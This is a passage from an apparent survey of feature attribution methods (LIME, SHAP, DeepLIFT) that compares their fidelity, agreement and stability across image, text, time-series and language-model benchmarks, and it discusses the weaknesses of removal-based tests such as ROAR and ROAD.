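Because DeepLIFT scores pixels and LIME scores superpixels, a deletion test that removes single pixels can favor either method. Suppose a superpixel has four pixels and the network uses only one. DeepLIFT can rank that pixel first, so the output drops at the first removal. LIME gives all four pixels the same score, so the test has to remove 2.5 pixels on average before the output drops. Now suppose the network responds to two patches of four pixels, each of which adds 1 to the output as long as any of its pixels remains. Removing all four pixels of one patch lowers the output by 1, but removing two from each patch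 changes nothing. With a method that scores whole patches, the test always removes one patch completely before starting on the other, so the method does well even if its scores contain no more information about the network than pixel-level scores do.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) ran 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. On small images of digits and clothes, most methods beat random scores on nearly every measure. On large photographs, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM each beat DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on some measures and lost to them on others. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions using a network's last convolutional layer, and Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the coarseness of the scores explains the pattern.

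One of their measures illustrates the problem well. They pasted a patch into each photograph that made the network change its answer, then compared the patch $P$ with the equally large set $T$ of top-scoring pixels:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T \cup P|}.$$

KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM clearly did best, but the coverage score can penalize a faithful pixel ranking. If a patch has 1,000 pixels and a method ranks 500 of them in its top 1,000, the two sets share 500 of 1,500 distinct pixels, so coverage is only 0.33. A superpixel that happens to match the patch scores 1. The network may rely on some of the patch's pixels much more than others, in which case a faithful ranking may leave the less important ones out of its top 1,000.

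Gevaert and colleagues also used tests that remove whole segments of the image. Their segment version of faithfulness correlation was much less noisy on large photographs, because 100 random sets are a better sample of about 100 segments than of 50,176 pixels. However, they scored each segment by averaging the absolute values of its pixel scores, so a segment with scores of 1 and −1 counts as important even though the two cancel. This affects DeepLIFT more than KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP's scores have the same sign throughout a superpixel.

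### LATEC's ranking of LIME, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP

The largest comparison that includes all three methods is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 measures, 11 of fidelity and the rest of stability or simplicity. The data are images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. LATEC uses three datasets of each type and three networks for each dataset, for a total of 7,560 combinations. One of the three networks is always a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

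Klein and colleagues ranked the methods on each measure, combining the scores from all the datasets and networks of one type. These are the average ranks over the fidelity measures, where 1 is best:

| Method | Images (17 methods) | Volumes (17 methods) | Volumes, without three suspect measures | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | **4.8** | 9.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | **7.2** | **5.0** | 5.8 |
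| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 11.0 | **5.2** |

The fourth column leaves out three measures that all gave the same ranking of the 17 methods on volumes, which was nearly the order in which the paper lists them. This looks more like tied scores than a real result. Without these measures, DeepLIFT's lead on volumes is much clearer.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked close to last. Klein and colleagues point out that both depend on how well the superpixels or grid cells suit the image, which is hard to tune. When Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on their colour-counting network, the choice of superpixels alone decided whether it passed. But the way pixels are grouped cannot fully explain the low rankings. In one of LATEC's deletion tests, which removes whole segments, LIME still ranked 12th and KernelSHAP 13th, while DeepSHAP ranked 4th and DeepLIFT 7th.

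Gevaert and colleagues' results on ImageNet were more favourable to LIME and KernelSHAP. They ran a pilot on 64 photographs, dropped the measures that ranked methods inconsistently, and preferred removing segments to removing pixels. On the remaining measures, LIME and KernelSHAP were comparable with DeepSHAP, though much slower. How LIME and KernelSHAP rank on photographs therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

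LATEC's ranks also do not show how far apart the methods are. The benchmark includes no random scores for comparison, so it cannot show whether the lowest-ranked methods are of any use.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied less across measures than random ranks would, at a significance level of 10%. On images, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP passed in a large majority of cases, but DeepLIFT passed in only about 27%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. These figures include measures of stability and simplicity as well as fidelity. On fidelity alone, DeepLIFT ranked 2nd on the deletion test and 14th on another removal test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), so a study that used only one of these tests could have rated it among the best methods or among the worst. Consistent ranks do not show that a method is good, since KernelSHAP ranked poorly on most measures.

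### DeepSHAP against DeepLIFT, image by image

KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP both estimate SHAP values, yet they are almost ten places apart in LATEC's rankings on images. Klein and colleagues advise against assuming that one SHAP method will perform like another. DeepSHAP is more directly comparable with DeepLIFT, because both score single pixels and they differ mainly in how many references they use.

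Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on between 60% and 80% of ImageNet images for most measures. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every measure.

A likely reason is that handwritten digits have a natural reference, the blank background. Averaging over other digits adds comparisons that a removal test doesn't use. Photographs have no colour that represents an empty area, so using a single reference assigns too little importance to any pixel that resembles it. However, the two methods' average scores were very similar, even where DeepSHAP scored higher on most images. DeepSHAP is also much slower, so the improvement may not justify the extra computing time. In LATEC, DeepSHAP outperformed DeepLIFT on images but not on volumes or point clouds.

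### Text classifiers

For text, LIME and KernelSHAP usually switch whole words on and off. A method that works backwards through the network scores every number in a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. The evaluator has to combine these scores into one per word. Adding them preserves completeness, but some studies take their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), which discards the sign.

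The choice had a large effect on some methods in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, an early comparison by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020). They explained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that reads the text word by word) and BERT (an early transformer) on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. To test fidelity, they masked the 10% of words ranked most important, then 20%, and so on, and measured how fast the classifier's performance fell.

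Gradient methods did best on this test. LIME and Shapley value sampling were considerably less faithful and took longer. But some of the gradient methods did well only with the L2 norm. For BERT on tweets, gradient times input scored 0.754 with the L2 norm and 0.307 with an average, while plain gradients scored about 0.70 with either. Shapley value sampling scored 0.667 and LIME 0.553. These scores combine five properties, including agreement with human markings, so they are only a rough guide to fidelity. The study tested a few methods to represent each family and did not include DeepLIFT.

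Simons (2023), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, found that integrated gradients did better than LIME and KernelSHAP on a BERT-based fact-checker. Simons used 300 samples each for LIME and KernelSHAP, which may have been too few for longer texts, and suggested using more.

*DeepFaith* (2025), which introduces a new attribution method, also tests DeepLIFT and LIME with ten fidelity measures. DeepLIFT did better on IMDb film reviews, with an average rank of 6.1 to LIME's 7.7 for an LSTM and 6.4 to 6.8 for a transformer. LIME did clearly better for an LSTM on AG News, a set of news articles, with an average rank of 4.6 to DeepLIFT's 7.9. LIME had lower infidelity and a higher insertion score in all three cases, so DeepLIFT's better ranks on IMDb came from other measures, such as deletion. Both methods had faithfulness correlations of only 0.019 to 0.061, which means their attributions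 barely predicted which sets of words would change the output most.

### Time series

Attribution methods for time series score every feature at every time step. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 datasets with 50 features and 50 time steps, and shifted the values in a known region up for one class and down for the other. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers on the data, and analysed only the models with an accuracy above 95%. They tested DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling, but not LIME or KernelSHAP.

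No method was clearly better than the others, and many results were close to random. The methods usually found the right time steps but then gave high scores to nearly all the features at those steps. The type of network mattered more than the attribution method. The heatmaps were much more accurate when a network designed for images processed the same data arranged as a picture.

Some of the low scores may not be errors, because the shifted region contained many redundant values. A network could be accurate while using only some of them, and a faithful attribution might then miss the rest. High scores outside the region are more likely to be errors, since the values there carried no information about the class. Scoring the time steps first, and then the features within the important steps, improved the results. On one dataset, this raised the precision-recall score of plain gradients from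 0.331 to 0.399, above DeepSHAP's 0.344.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on hospital records in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. They explained about 1,000 samples per task and scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The table gives each method's wins out of nine.

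| Method | Against DeepLIFT | Against LIME | Against KernelSHAP | Against random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 6 | 7 | – | 9 |
| DeepLIFT | – | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| LIME | 4 | – | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

KernelSHAP did better than the other two methods, but the evidence is weak. If two methods were equally good and the nine cases were independent, a given method would still win at least seven of them about 9% of the time. These cases share patients and networks, so they provide weaker evidence than nine independent cases would. KernelSHAP also took almost five times as long as LIME, which used only 200 samples, so the extra computation may explain part of its lead.

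DeepLIFT lost to random scores three times, all on networks with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Fan and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules work poorly when later parts of a network compensate for a change in earlier ones. A method designed for attention beat DeepLIFT in five of the six cases where both could run.

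Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with KernelSHAP, and they advise against using either on such networks.

### Language models

Explaining models that write their answers takes much more computation. Each query requires the model to generate text, and a free-text answer provides no single number to explain. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, estimates that a KernelSHAP explanation with 512 word combinations would take between 4 and 41 minutes on an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its answer. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists computation as a limit on using SHAP for long texts. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) notes that an earlier study using SHAP covered only about 100 samples, and uses a variant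 of LIME instead to cover tens of thousands.

DeepLIFT is missing because it needs the model's weights, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private, and because it needs rules suited to attention. Some studies leave out all three methods. For example, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests attributions on GPT-2 and Llama-2 but compares only methods based on attention or internal activations.

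Delaunay reduced the computing time by using language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in a single pass, so an explanation takes one to three seconds. The main test used the smallest of five models, with 0.8 billion parameters, and 100 inputs. The inputs were invented emergency-room notes and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The model answered a three-way question and a yes/no question about each input.

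| Task | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, KernelSHAP | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three-way | **0.663** | 0.658 | 0.289 | **0.260** |
| Sentence pairs, yes/no | **0.569** | 0.563 | 0.222 | **0.203** |
| Emergency notes, three-way | **0.464** | 0.453 | −0.022 | **−0.065** |
| Emergency notes, yes/no | **0.455** | 0.422 | −0.096 | **−0.108** |

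LIME always scores better on comprehensiveness (higher is better), and KernelSHAP always scores better on sufficiency (lower is better). The gaps are small, but they fit how the two methods weight texts with words removed. LIME gives most weight to texts with few words missing, which resemble those in a comprehensiveness test. KernelSHAP also gives a lot of weight to texts with only a few words left, as in a sufficiency test. Negative sufficiency values mean the model was more confident when given only the top words than when given the whole note.

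Both methods had higher comprehensiveness than single-word removal on every task, and far higher than random scores, which got between 0.052 and 0.195. But single-word removal did best in the TriggerLLM test, where one word controlled the answer. It can miss words when any one of them would be enough to produce the answer, such as two symptoms that would each make a case urgent. Scoring word fragments instead of whole words made little difference, changing comprehensiveness and sufficiency by at most 0.03.

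Delaunay also applied KernelSHAP to the log-odds instead of the probability. Across four models, this improved comprehensiveness when the test measured log-odds, but made no significant difference when the test measured probability.

### Changing a language model's internal features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored internal features rather than words in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any one time. Xie and Al-Moubayed then trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probe.

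A test of the SHAP scores increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Over 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the change was 0.256. The correlation for direction was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The result for direction says little about SHAP, because of how the study averaged the scores. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the SHAP value in one sentence is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean over 100 background sentences. Averaged over the 2,000 test sentences, this becomes

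$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j).$$

Both means come from random samples of the same dataset, so their difference is mostly sampling error, and the sign of $\Phi_j$ would be nearly random even if the probe matched GPT-2 perfectly. Increasing a feature also tests a slope, which for the probe is the weight $w_j$. These weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the change.

A fairer check used each sentence's own SHAP values and switched its features off one at a time. Among the features active in each sentence, the average correlation was 0.202 for importance and 0.144 for direction. With DeepSHAP on a small neural-network probe, the averages were 0.077 and 0.094.

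These correlations are still weak, but SHAP explained the probe, while the intervention changed GPT-2. SHAP may have explained the probe poorly, or the probe and GPT-2 may use the features differently. The SHAP values are exact on the linear probe, so better estimation could not have improved the correlations. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not run LIME or plain DeepLIFT, but both would have given the same scores on that probe with the same baseline and on/off switches.

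They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP scored 0.792 at distinguishing the features that had changed from those that hadn't, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, it scored just 0.520. SHAP gives little credit to a feature that the deletion has switched off, because it looks like any other inactive feature.

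## How much the three methods disagree, and how repeatable each is

Some studies compare attributions with each other instead of testing them against the model, so they can't show which method is right. They measure how much the attributions depend on the choice of method, and how much one method's scores change when the input changes slightly or stays the same.

### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. Nearly all thought LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values were not directly comparable, so they did not count different numbers as a conflict. They cared whether the explanations agreed on the top features, their order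 and their signs.

Krishna and colleagues built their measures on these answers. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of $k$ features with the largest absolute scores under two methods, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Both also divide by $k$.

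An example comes from Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *XMENTOR*, who explained a model that predicts which files of Java code contain bugs:

| Feature of the file | LIME score (rank) | SHAP score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 0.24 (1) | 0.22 (1) |
| Execution paths, maximum | 0.09 (2) | 0.08 (3) |
| Execution paths, mean | 0.07 (3) | −0.03 (4) |
| Lines added | 0.06 (4) | 0.01 (5) |
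| Lines deleted | 0.06 (5) | 0.14 (2) |

With $k = 5$, feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is only 0.2. Rank agreement is a harsh measure. SHAP ranks one feature second instead of fifth, which pushes three others down a place, but both methods rank the other four in the same order.

Two random rankings of $d$ features have an average feature agreement of $k/d$ and rank agreement of $1/d$. The COMPAS data have seven features, and Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$, so random rankings would average 0.71 for feature agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement. Feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 there, because any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three.

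### LIME against SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed most on photographs. Krishna and colleagues report a feature agreement of 0.95, a sign agreement of 0.92 and a rank agreement of 0.85 for the image network ResNet-18. Both methods scored the same segments, taken from maps that outline the objects in each image. These maps often have only a few regions, which makes agreement easier.

Agreement was much lower on news articles, which Krishna and colleagues classified with an LSTM. They compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of the six methods, though random lists would get only about 0.02. KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were mostly 0.2 to 0.4, and LIME's were 0.4 to 0.6. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 500 altered copies per text. Krishna and colleagues found that using more copies barely changed the scores,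 but small changes can still reorder nearly tied words. Some of KernelSHAP's disagreement may therefore be sampling error.

Sampling error can't fully explain the disagreement. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP covered all 128 combinations of features and so returned exact Shapley values, but the methods still disagreed.

Roy and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP disagreed on the rank of features far more often than on their sign. A credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), reports a similar result for rankings over a whole dataset. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered those eight differently, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

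### DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP

These studies did not include DeepLIFT, but Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared it with LIME, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP in *Order in the Court*. They used two text models: a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. With each method, they ranked every word by importance in 500 test examples from each of five datasets. Kendall's correlation is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the lowest and highest dataset averages.

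| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| LIME and GradientSHAP | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| LIME and DeepSHAP | 0.16 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP | 0.26 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.58 to 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.22 to 0.81 | 0.04 to 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.1 means that two methods put 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On DistilBERT, the two estimators of SHAP values agreed about as poorly as LIME and DeepLIFT did. DeepSHAP agreed most closely with DeepLIFT, whose backward pass it uses.

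Part of the disagreement on DistilBERT is probably estimation error. GradientSHAP with a single baseline and no added noise estimates integrated gradients, yet its correlation with integrated gradients was only 0.39 to 0.55. The correlation also weights the order of filler words as heavily as the order of decisive ones.

Averaging over many inputs can hide disagreement between methods. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), which explains a model of sleep recordings, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked the recording channels almost identically overall (a rank correlation of 0.93), but they agreed less about when some channels mattered.

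### How practitioners choose

In a separate online study of how people deal with conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Ordinary cases would probably show more disagreement, because for each pair of methods the study used the defendant on whom their rank correlation was highest.

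When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third cited the method's theory or publication date, about a third preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven relied on rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. People who choose by intuition favour the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

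Roy and colleagues instead merge the explanations into one list by voting on ranks and signs. Nearly 90% of the 42 practitioners they surveyed preferred the merged list, which is evidence of its convenience rather than its accuracy. The vote among LIME, SHAP and a third method, BreakDown, is also lopsided. BreakDown's scores add up to the prediction, as SHAP's do, and these two methods agreed with each other most, so together they can outvote LIME without being more accurate.

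### Rerunning a method on the same input

Because LIME and KernelSHAP sample at random, their scores vary from run to run, unlike DeepLIFT's with a fixed reference.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this run-to-run noise on a random forest that predicts income from 12 features. Between two runs on the same person, the median rank correlation was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution changed by a median of 0.0009 for KernelSHAP and 0.0044 for LIME. However, KernelSHAP used 60,000 queries (1,500 feature combinations with 40 background rows each), compared with 5,000 for LIME.

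These reruns kept the 40 background rows fixed, so they don't measure how much the scores vary with the choice of rows. The scores depend on the model's average output over those rows, which has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.05$ if the outputs have a standard deviation of, say, 0.3. A new draw of background rows could therefore change the scores much more than a new draw of combinations.

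Patel then grouped age into a few bins and replaced each value with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest. With five equally wide bins, LIME's coefficient for age changed by a median of 0.0013, less than the 0.0023 difference between two runs on the original data. Comparing one run before the rounding with one run after it could not have distinguished the effect from noise, so Patel could measure it only by using the same random draws both times.

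Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP 50 times per input and compared the sets of top features using Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If two runs share three of their top four features, the similarity is 3/5. On data with 10 features, KernelSHAP gave the same top features in every run, because its default number of samples is enough to cover every combination of up to 11 features. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, its results varied too, and they concluded that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. Explanations of neural networks and support vector machines varied most. This fits the argument in *Position* (2026) that stability is a property of the model and method together.

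### Changing the input slightly

Small changes to the input can change the scores of all three methods, even without sampling error. LIME's default bins for tabular data cause jumps in its scores. For example, if a quartile ends at age 40, people aged 39.9 and 40.1 fall in different bins, and LIME compares each with a different set of ages.

DeepLIFT's attributions can also change abruptly between nearby points. On the minimum network with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule attributes 0 to the first input and 3 to the second at (3.1, 3), but 3 to the first and 0 to the second at (3, 3.1). At both points, the output is 3 and the exact Shapley value is 1.5 for each input.

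In trained networks, however, DeepLIFT looks far steadier than the others. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, ran all three methods on the same neural networks for five tabular datasets. They made slightly altered copies of each test point by moving its numerical values about 5% of the way towards a typical point from a nearby cluster and occasionally swapping a category. They kept the copies with the same predicted class. The robustness score is the average rank correlation between the attribution for the original and the attributions for its copies:

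| Dataset | Features | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 0.178 | 0.135 | **0.850** |
| Bank | 14 | 0.331 | 0.103 | **0.787** |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 16 | 0.228 | 0.093 | **0.842** |
| Cancer | 15 | 0.561 | 0.173 | **0.984** |
| White wine | 9 | 0.540 | 0.361 | **0.930** |

Vascotto and colleagues dropped LIME and SHAP because they found both too unstable for their purposes. But their score mixes the two kinds of repeatability, because LIME and sampled SHAP normally use new random draws for each altered copy of a point. The estimates would differ from the original's even if the copy were identical. Rerunning the methods on the unaltered points would have separated the two effects. They also don't report sample sizes or say which SHAP estimator they used.

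The SHAP scores are suspiciously low. Exact Shapley values are averages of differences in the network's output, so they change gradually if the output does. On the wine data, KernelSHAP's default budget would cover all 512 combinations and leave no sampling error, yet SHAP scored only 0.361. The low scores seem more likely to come from a very small budget or a new background for each explanation than from SHAP itself. The table is therefore weak evidence about SHAP, but it shows that DeepLIFT's scores changed little in these tests.

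Nor does a high score imply fidelity, since an attribution that ignores the network can also be stable.

### Noise in fidelity scores

Sampling error makes a method look less faithful than it would with more computation. Suppose the sampling adds an independent error with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ to each feature's score. Then

$$\text{expected infidelity} = \text{infidelity without noise} + \tau^2 \times \text{average number of features removed}.$$

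On the minimum network at $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, LIME's infidelity was 0.44 and SHAP's was 0.67 when all three removals were equally likely. The test removed 4/3 features on average, so a sampling error with a standard deviation of about 0.41 in each LIME score would eliminate LIME's lead over exact SHAP.

Taking more samples for each explanation reduces this penalty, but testing more inputs doesn't, because the squared errors don't cancel. DeepLIFT doesn't have this penalty, so a comparison that uses few samples favours DeepLIFT. The number of samples probably also explains why KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling got such different errors in XAI-Units.

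A fidelity study should therefore report the number of model queries, including the background rows, and how much each method's score varies between reruns. If two methods differ by less than that variation, a single run of each isn't enough to rank them.

Rerunning an explanation method shows how much its results vary, but not whether they are consistently wrong. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, LIME kept missing locally important features at some points over 100 runs. At one of these points, it found all three important features when the researchers cut its sampling range to a tenth of the original width. More runs at the original width would not have corrected the error.

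Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that the disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a definition of a missing feature, a path from the baseline to the input, and a distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise both methods can be right. For example, one may report a feature's slope and the other its contribution, and the two can have opposite signs.

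Agreement does not prove fidelity, since DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and DeepSHAP can give the same misleading scores on the minimum network. Neely and colleagues therefore advise against grading a method by its agreement with others unless the correct ranking is known. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' online study had a better rule, which was to choose between two conflicting explanations according to whether one wants a comparison with a baseline or the model's behaviour close to the input.

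## Whether fidelity scores can be trusted

A fidelity score can settle a disagreement between SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT only if it measures fidelity. Most scores are computed by removing features and recording how the classifier's output changes, and researchers have found that this can mislead in several ways. Each remedy they have proposed has its own problems.

### Inputs unlike the training data

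A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in a network's training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of information the network relied on, or it may be the unfamiliar black pixels themselves. The second effect can be very large. In the experiment by Hooker and colleagues described earlier, replacing a random 90% of the pixels left a network with almost no accuracy, although a retrained network could still classify most of the images correctly.

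Choosing a better replacement value does not solve the problem. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the baselines that remove the most information also move images away from the training data fastest. Using a model to fill the removed regions with plausible content did not resolve this either. Insertion tests have a related weakness. Because they start from an image unlike the training data, they give higher scores to attributions that return the network to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, whether or not those attributions rank the features correctly.

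The gap between real and altered inputs is also a security problem, because someone can exploit it to make a model look harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations. Sarpong and Commey list such manipulation among the common failures of attribution methods.

### Retraining and the wrong model

ROAR deals with strange inputs by training a new network on images that already have the top-ranked pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues checked it on artificial data with 16 features, generated as

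$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly exposed the ranking as bad.

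However, the fixed model may have failed because it used the twelve "uninformative" features. A linear model can use them to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the four informative ones. It then relies on all 16, so a faithful attribution should give the twelve some credit. Removing the twelve leaves $\eta$ in the other four, and the predictions get worse. A retrained model can learn to cancel $\eta$ using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore found the features that matter for predicting the label, which are not necessarily the ones the original model used.

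The same thing can happen with photographs. Suppose a network recognises ships by the water around them, and an attribution correctly highlights the water. ROAR removes the water, and the new network learns to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network.

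Hooker and colleagues found that, on three sets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings or an edge detector. Only methods that combined many noisy gradients, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better. They did not test SHAP, LIME or DeepLIFT. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR with DeepSHAP on CIFAR-10, and accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

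### How the shape of the removed region affects ROAR

DeepSHAP's poor result may partly reflect the shape of its heatmaps. Song and colleagues ran ROAR on photographs of birds, removing either scattered pixels or a single rectangle at random. A network can often infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird. With half of each image removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for a rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%.

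Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved the score in 74. Among the unprocessed heatmaps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

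This could lead ROAR to favour LIME and KernelSHAP over DeepLIFT even if their attributions were no more faithful. LIME and KernelSHAP usually score superpixels, so ROAR removes whole patches, whereas DeepLIFT's top pixels are often scattered. Song and colleagues did not test these methods, but the CIFAR-10 study found a similar effect after smoothing the heatmaps of its own method. The unsmoothed heatmaps had scored slightly worse than those of the two best methods, and smoothing removed the difference.

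Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution can lose all its information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. In their example, the label equals the first of two features, and the original attribution points to one feature or the other depending on the model. A processed version always points to the first feature, so it can't be used to distinguish between the models. It still scores better because removing the first feature always removes the information about the label.

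The shape of the removed region can also make a good attribution look bad. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution picks out the object. But if ROAR replaces those pixels with a fixed colour, the new network can still infer the answer from the position of the replaced region, so its accuracy never drops.

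They found the same leak in practice. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network only on masks showing which pixels an attribution had selected, without any colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

### Less visible gaps

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Some neighbours may also be missing, so ROAD sets up one equation per missing pixel and solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness. The original network classifies the result without retraining.

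Rong and colleagues checked whether a fidelity test based on removing pixels gives consistent results. They ranked eight attribution methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A consistent test should give similar rankings both times.

| Rank correlation between | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
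|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining and no retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining and no retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When ROAD is used to fill in the removed pixels, retraining the classifier barely changes how the explanation methods rank, so evaluators can skip retraining. They can then test the original model, and evaluating one method takes 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

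The figures show that ROAD is more consistent than ROAR, but not that its rankings are correct. Two removal orders can agree because they share a bias, and ROAD has at least one. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images, because its method of filling in removed values assumes that neighbouring values are similar. Neighbouring columns in a loan application need not have similar values.

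### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

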